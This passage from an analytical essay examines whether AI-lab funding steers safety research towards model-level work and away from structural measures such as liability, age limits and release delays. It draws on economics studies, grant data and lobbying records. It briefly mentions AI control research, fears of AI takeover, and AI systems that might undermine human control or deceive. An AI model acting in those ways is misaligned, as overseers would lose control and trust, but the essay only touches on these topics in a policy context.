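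There is a reasonable case for studying models first. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature. AISI likewise considers the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A regulator could not sensibly make releases depend on a test that doesn't work, so some structural measures need better model-level research first. Age limits and liability do not have to wait for that research, because a court can decide who pays for an injury without knowing what a model was trying to do.

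### Evaluations of structural measures

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published one of the few direct estimates of the effect of limiting AI development. Anthropic had announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The project's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The figure may be so low partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

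This estimate is a model's forecast, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. It also covers only one possible benefit of the delay. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities. Donations and grants fund the project, and its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and signed the forum's letter. His group might have been expected to favour a pause, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain its low estimate.

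Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used this limit on deployment as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions.

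Their method, difference in differences, would work for many structural measures. If $A$ is a place that adopts a rule and $B$ a place that does not, the estimated effect is

$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose one state bans companion chatbots for children, and hospital visits for self-harm among teenagers there fall from 50 to 42 per 100,000. In a neighbouring state without a ban, they fall from 48 to 45. The estimated effect of the ban is −8 − (−3) = −5, or five fewer visits per 100,000. This estimate is valid only if visits in the two states would have followed the same trend without the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured productivity and evasion rather than safety, so their study shows some of the downsides of a block but not whether it protected anyone.

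The closest evidence on age limits for chatbots comes from pornography sites, which many American states now require to check visitors' ages. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and other academic researchers found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51% in states with such laws. Searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by 24%. Age limits on chatbots could similarly push teenagers towards less careful companies. However, search data don't show users' ages, so the laws may have kept out more children than these totals suggest.

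The closest comparison for a school ban on AI is a school ban on phones. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools in *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use*. Pupils at schools that restricted phones had no better mental wellbeing than pupils at schools that allowed them. The British government's health research institute paid for the study. The study was observational, and schools with more troubled pupils may have been more likely to adopt strict rules. A ban on AI would also affect homework more than a ban on phones does.

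The best evidence about an AI law comes from New York City, which requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the nonprofit Data & Society had students check 391 employers. They found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the team could not tell how many of the others had broken it. New York State's comptroller, an elected official with a taxpayer-funded office, later reviewed the city's enforcement. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. This suggests that weak drafting and enforcement can make a structural measure fail even when the idea behind it is sound.

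Governments, universities and nonprofits carried out these studies, and several of the results reflect poorly on structural measures, so labs have no obvious reason to fear all such research. Labs could also make it much better by giving access to their usage records, which none of these researchers had. Those records could show whether teenagers stopped using a chatbot after an age limit or gave a false birthday. An embedded assessor could study them without publishing anyone's conversations, but OpenAI's first four assessors have other assignments.

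## Testing whether funding is the cause

The labs' published grants, their research papers and the assignments of their outside assessors all focus more on model-level measures than on structural ones. Company funding could explain this pattern, but so could at least six other causes. Several may operate at once, so a test must estimate how much of the shortage of structural research the other causes leave unexplained.

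### Six rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs do the work that only they can do | Structural work is scarce inside labs, but not among the outsiders they fund | Labs' grants to outsiders are mostly model-level too |
| Researchers who fear a catastrophe locate the danger in the model | Equally worried researchers without lab money choose the same topics | Worried researchers without lab money do more structural work |
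| Computer scientists choose technical problems | The gap disappears within each discipline | Lab-funded law professors do less structural work than other law professors |
| Structural measures are hard to test before they exist | Tests are scarce but proposals are not, and tests increase once a law passes | Tests stay scarce for years after laws pass |
| The work appears in law and economics journals | Adding those journals to the count removes the shortage | The shortage remains |
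| Outsiders lack data, not money | Structural studies increase when companies share records, even without grants | Researchers with good data still avoid structural questions |

Labs' unique access to their own models doesn't explain why structural projects received only about 6% of the direct grant money traced earlier.

Fear of catastrophe is a more serious rival explanation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports interviews with people in the field about how AI might cause an existential disaster. The most common answer was a takeover by AI systems that don't share human goals. Someone who expects that will naturally want to work on the systems' goals. But the interviewees were most excited about research on interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance. Some saw the main danger as instability, extreme inequality or the collapse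 of institutions. Fear of a takeover can therefore explain why interpretability is popular, but it is a poor explanation for a lack of interest in governance.

The disciplinary explanation fits the conference papers well, since governance made up only about 1% of all safety papers, including those by authors without lab ties. The field's name may add to the effect. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that "AI safety" has come to refer mainly to technical research rather than legal, political or social research. However, labs and their donors may have helped to fix this narrow meaning, in which case the disciplinary explanation partly describes an effect of funding.

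Researchers may also have chosen their topics before they chose their employers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit went to places like DeepMind in the early 2010s. DeepMind let them work on alignment and interpretability, with more resources, research time and prestige than universities could offer. Anyone comparing lab and university researchers would wrongly conclude that the lab had given these people their interests. DeepMind might still have changed the field, because without its resources some of them would have published less or given up the subject.

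The data explanation differs from the others because labs control the data. If nobody studies age limits on chatbots because only labs have the usage records, the cause is the labs' decision not to share them, rather than funding. The remedy would be to give researchers access to the records, and independent grants alone would achieve little.

### Did the money come before the papers?

If grants steer researchers towards a topic, the money should arrive before the papers. A 2026 dataset on the genealogy of AI safety, posted on the forum LessWrong, allows a rough check. It contains 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, 79 grants worth about $764 million, and counts of the papers on each topic posted to a large preprint server.

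According to the compiler's summary, interpretability drew about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while governance money ran ahead of publications. The figure of 37 comes from a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{papers on the topic}}{\text{average papers per dollar across the field} \times \text{grants for the topic}}$$

"Attention" here means the number of papers with certain keywords in their titles or abstracts. Interpretability, one of the most popular topics by this count, grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025 with hardly any grants. Taken at face value, that is evidence against the idea that funders decide what gets studied.

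However, the funding figure in the ratio covers grants from philanthropies, governments and the labs' joint AI Safety Fund, but not what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their own interpretability researchers, even though Anthropic's staff wrote several of the papers that the compiler treats as milestones. It also excludes a $50 million investment in Goodfire, the interpretability company now assessing OpenAI, because investors expect a return.

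At the field's average rate, the interpretability papers would have cost 36.9 × $1.04 million, or about $38 million, so another $37 million of uncounted spending would close the gap. That would pay for 15 researchers for five years at $500,000 per person per year, the cost assumed earlier for a safety team. Adding lab salaries for other topics would lower the average number of papers per dollar and raise the amount needed, but a result this sensitive to missing salaries is weak evidence about whether money matters.

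The publication data behind the governance result have a similar weakness, because the preprint server holds few law review articles or think tank reports. One of the largest governance grants in the dataset was $55 million over five years to found CSET, which publishes many of its findings as reports. Governance funding would therefore seem to outpace governance research even if every grant produced plenty of it.

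Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. That year, technical safety received $24.6 million, so governance got about 43% of the money for the two areas. Not all governance research is structural, but a general lack of grants can't explain why structural research is so rare at machine learning conferences.

The ratio can't show whether the funding or the work came first, because it adds all the years together. The yearly figures are more useful, but they have gaps. The compiler found no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million after that, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Yet METR's predecessor began in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, and both had paid staff. Their early funding is missing from the records, which makes the work appear to have come first.

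Funding for research on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted, seems to have come before the rise in papers. Grants to Redwood Research began in 2021, but Redwood did not set out its formal control agenda until about 2023, so some of the earlier grants may have paid for other work that the compiler later classified as control. A proper test of timing would add lab payrolls and law journals, record what each grant was for when the funder made it, and compare each year's funding with the number of papers one to three years later. Even then, funding that came first might not have caused the growth, because funders often back topics that are already growing.

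### The same researchers before and after a grant

A better design matches each researcher who received lab money with a similar researcher who did not, then compares how the two researchers' work changed. This is the difference-in-differences method described earlier for chatbot bans, applied here to grants.

In the next table, every number is invented. Each group has 100 researchers, and "before" and "after" each cover three years.

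| | Papers before | Structural papers before | Papers after | Structural papers after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-funded | 600 | 144 (24%) | 900 | 135 (15%) | −9 points |
| Matched, unfunded | 600 | 138 (23%) | 650 | 130 (20%) | −3 points |

The estimated effect on the structural share is −9 − (−3) = −6 percentage points. The effect on the number of structural papers is (135 − 144) − (130 − 138) = −1 paper. The grants displaced almost no structural research. The share fell mainly because the grants paid for about 250 extra papers on other topics.

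The analyst also checks whether the two groups were following the same trend before the grants. Suppose the funded group's share had already fallen from 33% to 24% over the previous three years, while the matched group's fell from 26% to 23%. The difference between those changes is also −6 points, so the funded researchers were already leaving structural work at the same rate relative to the matched group, and the grants probably changed nothing.

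*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison for clean energy. It measured how closely each scientist's papers resembled the topic of a grant from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF). After the award, funded scientists' papers moved closer to the topic than those of their matched controls. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy programme that tries to attract scientists from other fields, and smaller for general calls such as the NSF's traditional ones.

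The study shows that funding can change which topics researchers work on, but the grants came from government, so it doesn't show that company money changes topics in a company's favour. It does suggest that a funding call that names its topics, as the AI Safety Fund's did, would have more effect on what researchers study than an unrestricted gift to a professor's lab.

Matching cannot account for researchers' plans. A scientist who had already decided to take up alignment is more likely to apply for an alignment grant, and would have changed topic even without it.

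In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, using their responses to targeted calls by the US National Institutes of Health. Persuading a scientist to work on even slightly different topics took a substantial amount of funding, because a new topic means learning new literature and methods, and often finding new collaborators.

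If AI safety researchers are like the scientists Myers studied, an AI lab would gain little by offering a liability scholar $50,000 in computing credits to study interpretability. Funding someone who already studies it would be much cheaper. This is industrial selection, and a before-and-after comparison would not detect it. But Myers's scientists worked on health, and many presumably ran laboratories full of specialised equipment. A doctoral student in computer science has less to give up by switching topics, so fellowships from AI labs may change research topics more than grants to professors do.

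### Near misses and the call for proposals

Comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed out separates the effect of funding from that of researchers' existing plans, because both groups sought the money. If reviewers scored the proposals and funded everything above 70, a proposal with 71 is probably not much better than one with 69. Luck partly determines which applicants near the cutoff get funded, so later differences in the two groups' topics are probably due to the grant.

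The Alignment Project invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, which leaves a small sample of at most 41 rejected finalists. If 20 researchers on each side of the funding cutoff published six papers each, and about a fifth of the papers were structural, the difference between the two groups' shares of structural papers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even assuming each researcher's papers were independent of one another. A funder would have to release scores from several rounds, with names removed, before anyone could detect an effect of six percentage points.

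The near-miss comparison also measures only the effect of winning, so it can miss the effect of the call itself, and data from more funding rounds would not fix this. Everyone who answers a call limited to alignment has already proposed an alignment project. Suppose 100 people apply, 30 of whom put aside plans for structural research in order to qualify. The funder picks 50 winners, including 15 of these 30. If the other 15 carry on with alignment anyway, because they have now read the literature and written a proposal, the analyst would find no effect, although the call had moved 30 people. If those 15 went back to their original plans, the analyst would find a large effect.

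To measure the effect of a funding call, an analyst has to compare people who were eligible for it with people who weren't, starting on the day the funder announced it. A call open only to certain countries or career stages would make this comparison possible.

Xia (2024), in *How Does Industry Shape Academic Science?*, compared university scientists in American counties where a large company chose to build a new plant with those in counties that narrowly lost, using publications from 1990 to 2020. Companies usually consider many counties and narrow them to a few before choosing. Scientists near the winning sites went on to write 19.7% more papers relevant to the company and 12.7% more papers that somebody later commercialised. They didn't publish less overall, and other researchers cited their work slightly more.

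The shift began when the company announced its choice, on average two years before the plant arrived. It still appeared when Xia excluded scientists who had worked with the company or taken its money. It happened only when the company actively funded research or employed highly skilled staff. Xia concludes that scientists turned towards the company's interests because they hoped for money or collaboration later.

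Expansions of existing plants had no such effect. Xia takes this as further evidence that attention matters more than direct ties, since an expansion also brings money and collaborators. Alternatively, nearby scientists may have already adjusted when the plant first came.

Xia also cites earlier work on agricultural biotechnology by Sohn, who found that universities within 50 miles of a company's research headquarters produced about 28.5% more research relevant to the industry after the company entered the field. Xia warns that other differences between those universities and the comparison group could account for some of the increase.

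If this happens in AI safety, lab money also affects researchers without grants, so they are not a clean comparison group. In the worked example, the unfunded researchers' structural share fell by three points. If hopes of a lab grant or a lab job caused all of that fall, the true effect of lab money was nine points, not the six that the standard calculation found. AI safety has no equivalent of the losing counties, because researchers everywhere know that labs are hiring.

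### When the money stops

Studying what happens when a funder leaves can be as informative as studying what happens when one arrives, especially if the funder leaves for reasons unrelated to the research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied sudden cuts in American federal funding. They used records of everyone paid from research grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017, and looked for narrow fields in which federal money temporarily fell by at least 40%. They compared researchers in those fields with researchers in fields without such a cut.

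Researchers affected by the federal funding cut published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be basic research with more citations. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. In fields that receive any private money, their private funding rose by 29%, which made up for only part of the federal cut. Of the patents that went to private companies, more than 40% went to the company funding the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

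These researchers' total funding fell at the same time as the share from companies rose. Babina and colleagues argue that a shortage of money alone would not have increased patenting, so the change of funder must have played a part. This is persuasive for patents but weaker evidence about research topics, because a scientist can patent work that another funder would have wanted published openly. In AI safety, a cut in government grants could likewise increase labs' influence even if no lab was trying to gain any.

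AI safety has abruptly lost a major funder at least twice, and both cases would be worth studying. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave named AI safety projects $18.7 million between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November for reasons unrelated to the grantees' research. An analyst could compare the topics the grantees studied afterward with those of researchers funded by other philanthropies, although some grantees probably found new donors quickly. Because FTX was not an AI lab, the comparison would test the effect of funding in general rather than AI company funding in particular.

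The other case, OpenAI's superalignment team, is closer to the claim. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, then disbanded it in May 2024. Following the former members would show whether they took up structural questions after leaving. Those who chose to leave may have done so because they disagreed with the lab, so those whose jobs disappeared would be the better sample.

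If research topics don't change after a funder leaves, that is only weak evidence that its money had no effect when it arrived. Switching topics takes time and effort, so someone who learned interpretability on a grant from an AI lab may stay with it for years after the grant ends.

None of these economists studied AI labs or structural safety measures. Their work makes it plausible that lab funding influences some researchers, particularly through targeted funding calls and the hope of future support, but it can't tell us how large the effect is in AI safety.

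### What labs do and what they lobby for

Two decisions by AI labs in 2026 count against the crudest version of the claim, that companies avoid every safety measure that costs them money. Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Both decisions are voluntary structural measures, and both presumably cost the companies money. Lab employees have also published research on licensing and on regulatory markets.

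Whether a lab will restrict itself nevertheless needs a separate test from whether its money changes what other people study. Anthropic wanted its six weeks for security and alignment, so a count of its publications from that period might find no work on structural measures. A lab could also pay ten professors to study release limits and never delay a release.

A company's conduct is some evidence of its motives. A company willing to lose money on a delay has less reason to discourage research on delays. But it can reverse its own delay at any time, and may view one imposed by a regulator or court differently. Its position on binding laws is better evidence of how it views imposed delays.

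Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which developers of frontier models would not be liable for certain disasters. The bill covers the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of more than $1 billion, including cases in which AI helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

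*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that the shield applies only if the company did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published safety and transparency reports. A careless company that published these reports would still be protected from the largest claims it could face. The shield would not cover a family's lawsuit over one teenager's dependence on a chatbot, because the case would not meet the bill's thresholds.

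The split shows that AI companies disagree about liability, but not that Anthropic welcomes binding limits in general. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates complained in October that a bill Anthropic had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the draft. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

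Leaked drafts are valuable evidence because public statements are a poor guide to what companies ask for in private. An analyst who had coded only Anthropic's statement on the Illinois bill would have recorded the company as favouring strict accountability, but the draft makes that conclusion less certain. A draft may only be an opening position, or an early version that nobody had checked carefully, and Anthropic's willingness to change the text counts in its favour.

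American lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on and how much it spent, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. That industry includes investors, chip makers and hundreds of companies that have never trained a frontier model, so we can't attribute the changes to any one lab without seeing its letters and proposed amendments.

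Labs have also disagreed about mandatory testing. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* covers a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

A lab's motive for publicly supporting a bill can be unclear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A lab might endorse it to get strict federal rules, to remove state rules, or both. Asking whether the lab would still support the bill without the override would help separate these motives.

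Other proposals separate liability more clearly from other issues. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. For each proposal, an analyst can record what a lab says in public, which amendments it requests, and whether it pays trade associations that lobby against its public position.

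These records could then be compared with the labs' grants. If resistance to liability drives what labs fund, OpenAI should fund less research on liability than Anthropic does. So far, that comparison isn't possible, because neither company is known to have funded any such research through the grants traced earlier. The two labs disagree about liability but have funded much the same kind of outside work. This fits a shared preference for technical research better than an effort by one of them to keep a particular law off the agenda, although private gifts to law schools could change that conclusion.

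## Choosing safeguards for company-funded research

A contract that lets researchers publish unwelcome results protects against outcome bias, but it doesn't help a liability scholar who had no grant to apply for. Anyone choosing a safeguard should therefore first identify the problem it needs to fix.

| Fault | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ties | Disclosure, with audits | Authors' and journals' time |
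| Outcome bias | Publication rights and registered studies | Paperwork, and less flexibility once a study starts |
| Company picks the recipients | Arm's-length or pooled funds | Committees and slower decisions |
| Agenda bias | Open calls that include structural questions | Reviewers from law and economics, and less money for technical work |
| Dependence on company money | Public funding or a levy | Taxpayers' or companies' money |
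| Company control of evidence | Legal rights to data and model access | Secure facilities, and some risk to privacy and trade secrets |

### Hidden ties

Disclosure takes little effort, but it fails when nobody checks it, as the audit of social media research showed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about their ties more than once, and to audit past papers. They also want journals to treat an omission like any other breach of publishing ethics, with penalties that could include retraction. To help honest authors avoid leaving out a grant by mistake, they suggest that journals share a database of ties.

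Companies can also be required to disclose their funding. Since 2013, American drug and device makers have had to report their payments to doctors in a public database. If AI companies had to do the same for grants, credits and early access to models, an auditor could look up a researcher's ties there instead of searching through CVs. Disclosure doesn't end such ties, though, as drug and device makers still pay doctors billions of dollars a year.

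### Biased results

A publication-rights clause in the grant contract lets researchers publish whatever they find and gives the company at most a short period to comment. A company gives up little by agreeing to it, but the clause is weak if the company also owns the data and can withdraw permission to use them.

Registration makes it harder to hide a study. Researchers enter the study in a public register before it starts and name the main outcome, so anyone can later check whether the results were published and whether the main outcome changed. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 (57%) found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Better routine care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, but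 such a large drop suggests that researchers had too much freedom in choosing what to report before registration.

Publishing a study plan does not guarantee a good study. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide to reviewing research on industry and health, cites a plan that British American Tobacco published in a journal with a dog on its editorial board.

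Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that the rules of open science can favour companies with private data. Open science is a movement that asks researchers to publish their plans, data and code, and registration is part of it. When Meta and a group of academics studied the 2020 US election, they cited their registered plans as assurance that they had hidden no results. One of their papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. During the study period, Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of such content on its platforms. The journal's reviewers had not known this, and it emerged later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to putting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution.

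Some journals go further with registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and promise to publish the results whatever they are. A company can get around this by analysing its own records first and proposing only the study that came out well. Suppose a lab tries 20 ways of measuring whether a useless break reminder helps users. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

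$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The lab could then invite academics to register that one analysis of the same records, and the journal would have to publish the result.

Independent researchers struggle to follow rules on study registration, data sharing and ethics approval. They often reuse old datasets, which some advocates of registration think are unsuitable for it, and platforms' terms can forbid them to share the data. They also need ethics approval, which journals have often waived for companies' experiments on users. A careful independent study can therefore look less rigorous than a biased company study.

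Journals could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to get independent ethics approval and register their experiments. Registration would also show how many experiments companies never publish. Editors could ask whether anyone at the company saw the results before the study was proposed, and they could count independence as a strength of a study's method, just as they count a large sample.

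### Who gets the money, and for what

In an arm's-length fund, the company pays and an independent committee chooses the recipients. A pooled fund combines money from several donors, so no single company can punish a grantee by withdrawing its share.

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit, has worked this way since 1980, with roughly half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the link despite the institute's industry funding.

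Routing company money through a respected intermediary isn't always enough to protect a study from the funder's influence. The alcohol industry helped pay for a trial of moderate drinking through the US National Institutes of Health, which cancelled the trial in 2018. According to CODES, the industry's money appears to have influenced the design so that the trial would produce favourable findings.

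Donors can also limit what pooled money funds. Even a completely independent committee can't fund structural work if the call for proposals admits only technical projects, as the AI Safety Fund's calls did. Adding donors could narrow the scope further if each one can object to topics it dislikes. But the Health Effects Institute also funds studies of whether air-quality rules have improved health, which test structural measures. A regulator pays half the institute's costs and has an obvious interest in that question. The lesson for AI is that a committee should set the scope after donors have committed their money, and should include people who might use the findings.

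Funders can address agenda bias directly through an open call that names structural questions, such as liability, licensing and release limits, as eligible topics and ideally reserves money for them. In British health research, the James Lind Alliance brings patients and clinicians together to rank unanswered questions about treatment. Crowe and colleagues (2015) found that drugs and vaccines made up 18% of the treatments in these priorities, compared with 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial ones. The patients and clinicians wanted a different mix of research from what either companies or public funders paid for.

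Deleting "technical projects only" from a call for proposals may not be enough, since the energy grants described earlier moved scientists most when the programme set out to attract people from other fields. A call can also fail if all its reviewers are computer scientists, or if a lab favours only the structural ideas that suit it, such as a licence its smaller rivals can't afford. Even so, adding a paragraph to the call and a few more reviewers would be an inexpensive remedy for agenda bias.

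### Public money and levies

Public funding lets researchers work without company grants, but it is much smaller than company research budgets. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, federal grants for research on misinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. If Meta had spent 1% of its 2024 research and development budget on studying its effects on people, that would have been $438 million in one year.

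Company funding can also affect who receives public funding. Researchers with industry grants publish more, which helps them win government grants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore suggest that public funders use disclosures to direct money towards independent work. Governments also have their own priorities. Britain's AISI chose a model-level agenda for its alignment fund, and the US government has cut research on misinformation.

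A levy makes companies fund research without letting them choose the recipients. Since 2005, Italy's medicines agency has used a 5% charge on drug companies' promotional spending to fund independent research on medicines, including drug comparisons that no manufacturer had much reason to pay for. In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary donations with a compulsory levy, a fifth of which goes to research through a public agency. It is too early to know whether this levy will shift research from players' traits to the design of games.

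A 0.1% levy on an AI lab with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, as much as OpenAI's superalignment programme offered once. But the research budget would still grow and shrink with the industry's sales, and companies would lobby over the rate and over who spends the money.

### Rights to data and models

Independent funding doesn't give researchers access to records that a company refuses to share. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call it an essential first step but say its effectiveness remains to be seen. Whether the right covers a chatbot's usage records depends on how regulators classify the chatbot.

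A law requiring companies to share data with researchers would need to specify which data, because companies that share voluntarily can withhold what researchers need to study some harms. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, arranged for four research teams to receive Meta's data on teenage users, but the teams may not ask which content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that 10.5% of the content seen by teenagers with body-image problems was close to eating-disorder material, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four teams cannot look for that kind of harm. A similar study of chatbots might give researchers the length of each conversation but not what the chatbot said.

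To protect privacy, researchers could analyse the data in a secure "clean room", as they do with US census data, and a board without competing interests could decide who gets access. Unreleased models would need similar protection, because a leak could help criminals as well as competitors. Governments could also require companies to publish internal research after a certain period. That might discourage companies from doing the research, so a milder rule could require them to disclose which experiments they had run but not the results.

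### OpenAI's grant for research on children

OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on children when it signed a charter at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026. The money goes to a research network. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions. Findings "will be published", including negative or inconclusive ones, which is a stronger commitment than permitting teams to publish.

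| Fault | What OpenAI's announcement offers | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ties | The donor and the amount, but no named teams | Partly |
| Outcome bias | Teams control their conclusions, and negative findings will appear | Mostly |
| Choice of recipients | Money for a network, with no selection procedure | Unclear |
| Agenda bias | Money for "shared measurement work" | Unclear |
| Dependence | A single pledge, with nothing about later funding | No |
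| Control of evidence | No promise of ChatGPT usage records | No |

The protection against outcome bias would be stronger if OpenAI also stated who publishes the findings, how soon, and whether OpenAI sees them first. EconoTimes noted that the company gave no timetable and did not say how the money would be divided.

OpenAI doesn't state who sets the questions. The charter on the French president's website, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026), has a section on independent research and an annex on how the programme is organised. Researchers can look there for the rules before joining. The coalition behind the network includes tech companies as well as governments, UN agencies and civil society groups, according to UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026).

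The Paris Peace Forum's earlier programme on children's online safety includes companies as members. Under its *Charte du Laboratoire pour la Protection de l’Enfance en Ligne* (2023), all members choose the themes of each year's call, and a committee of about a dozen, including companies, selects the projects. If the new network copied those rules, companies would help choose the research questions and who receives funding, and researchers would control only their findings. Nothing OpenAI has announced shows that the network will copy them.

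OpenAI has already decided that its money will pay for tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. Such tools could support safeguards at any level. For example, researchers could use a good questionnaire on emotional dependence to test retraining, a break reminder or an age limit equally well. But questions only about a teenager's self-control would steer researchers towards user-level safeguards, while questions about which features kept the teenager talking would steer them towards changes to the product.

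OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* supports legally requiring companies to assess risks to young people every year. This is a structural measure, so OpenAI's support for it is evidence that the company doesn't want to avoid such measures for children altogether. But if regulators adopted the network's tools for these assessments, a harm that the tools missed could go unregulated.

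SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a blog post, describes a separate OpenAI call for research on 13- to 17-year-olds, worth $5 million in total and up to $1 million per award. Reviewers score proposals partly on their ability to produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favour AI companies. This criterion, too, protects the independence of the findings. The call's subject, how generative AI affects teenagers' lives, seems broad enough to include a study of age limits.

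Timing is a bigger problem for that call. Applications opened on 8 September, the day OpenAI was due to finish introducing its new ChatGPT for Teens. No grantee could survey teenagers before the change, so OpenAI has the best records of how they used ChatGPT beforehand. A before-and-after study would need those records, and the right to publish is much less useful without them.

### Refusing company money

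Some universities refuse money from certain industries. In *Academic collaborations and public health*, Urai (2026) draws lessons for universities' fossil-fuel ties from Dutch universities' past partnerships with tobacco companies. The World Health Organization and many academics see an "irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health, but many universities defend working with fossil-fuel companies if the work is linked to the energy transition. Urai argues that both industries obstruct health and environmental policy, and finds that they use the same tactics, including casting doubt on risks and stressing consumers' responsibility.

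Funding from AI labs is closer to the fossil-fuel case, because a university can argue that the money makes the product safer. But an exemption for useful work can create agenda bias. A university that takes oil money only for research on the energy transition still lets the company choose which parts of the transition to fund. Similarly, a rule that allowed lab money only for "AI safety" could lead to many interpretability grants and no studies of liability.

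The case for refusing company funding is that other safeguards leave the financial tie in place and, according to CODES, preventing a conflict of interest is more effective than declaring it. Refusal is also simple to enforce, since nobody has to judge whether a particular contract gives the company too much control.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall", even though they are among the industry's sharpest critics. Collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their findings reach products. In AI, researchers who cut all ties would lose early access to frontier models and might have to study older or smaller ones. If a new way of detecting deception works only on the largest models, they could not learn this until a lab released one. Refusing cash while accepting access, as METR does, avoids much of this loss but leaves researchers dependent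 on the lab.

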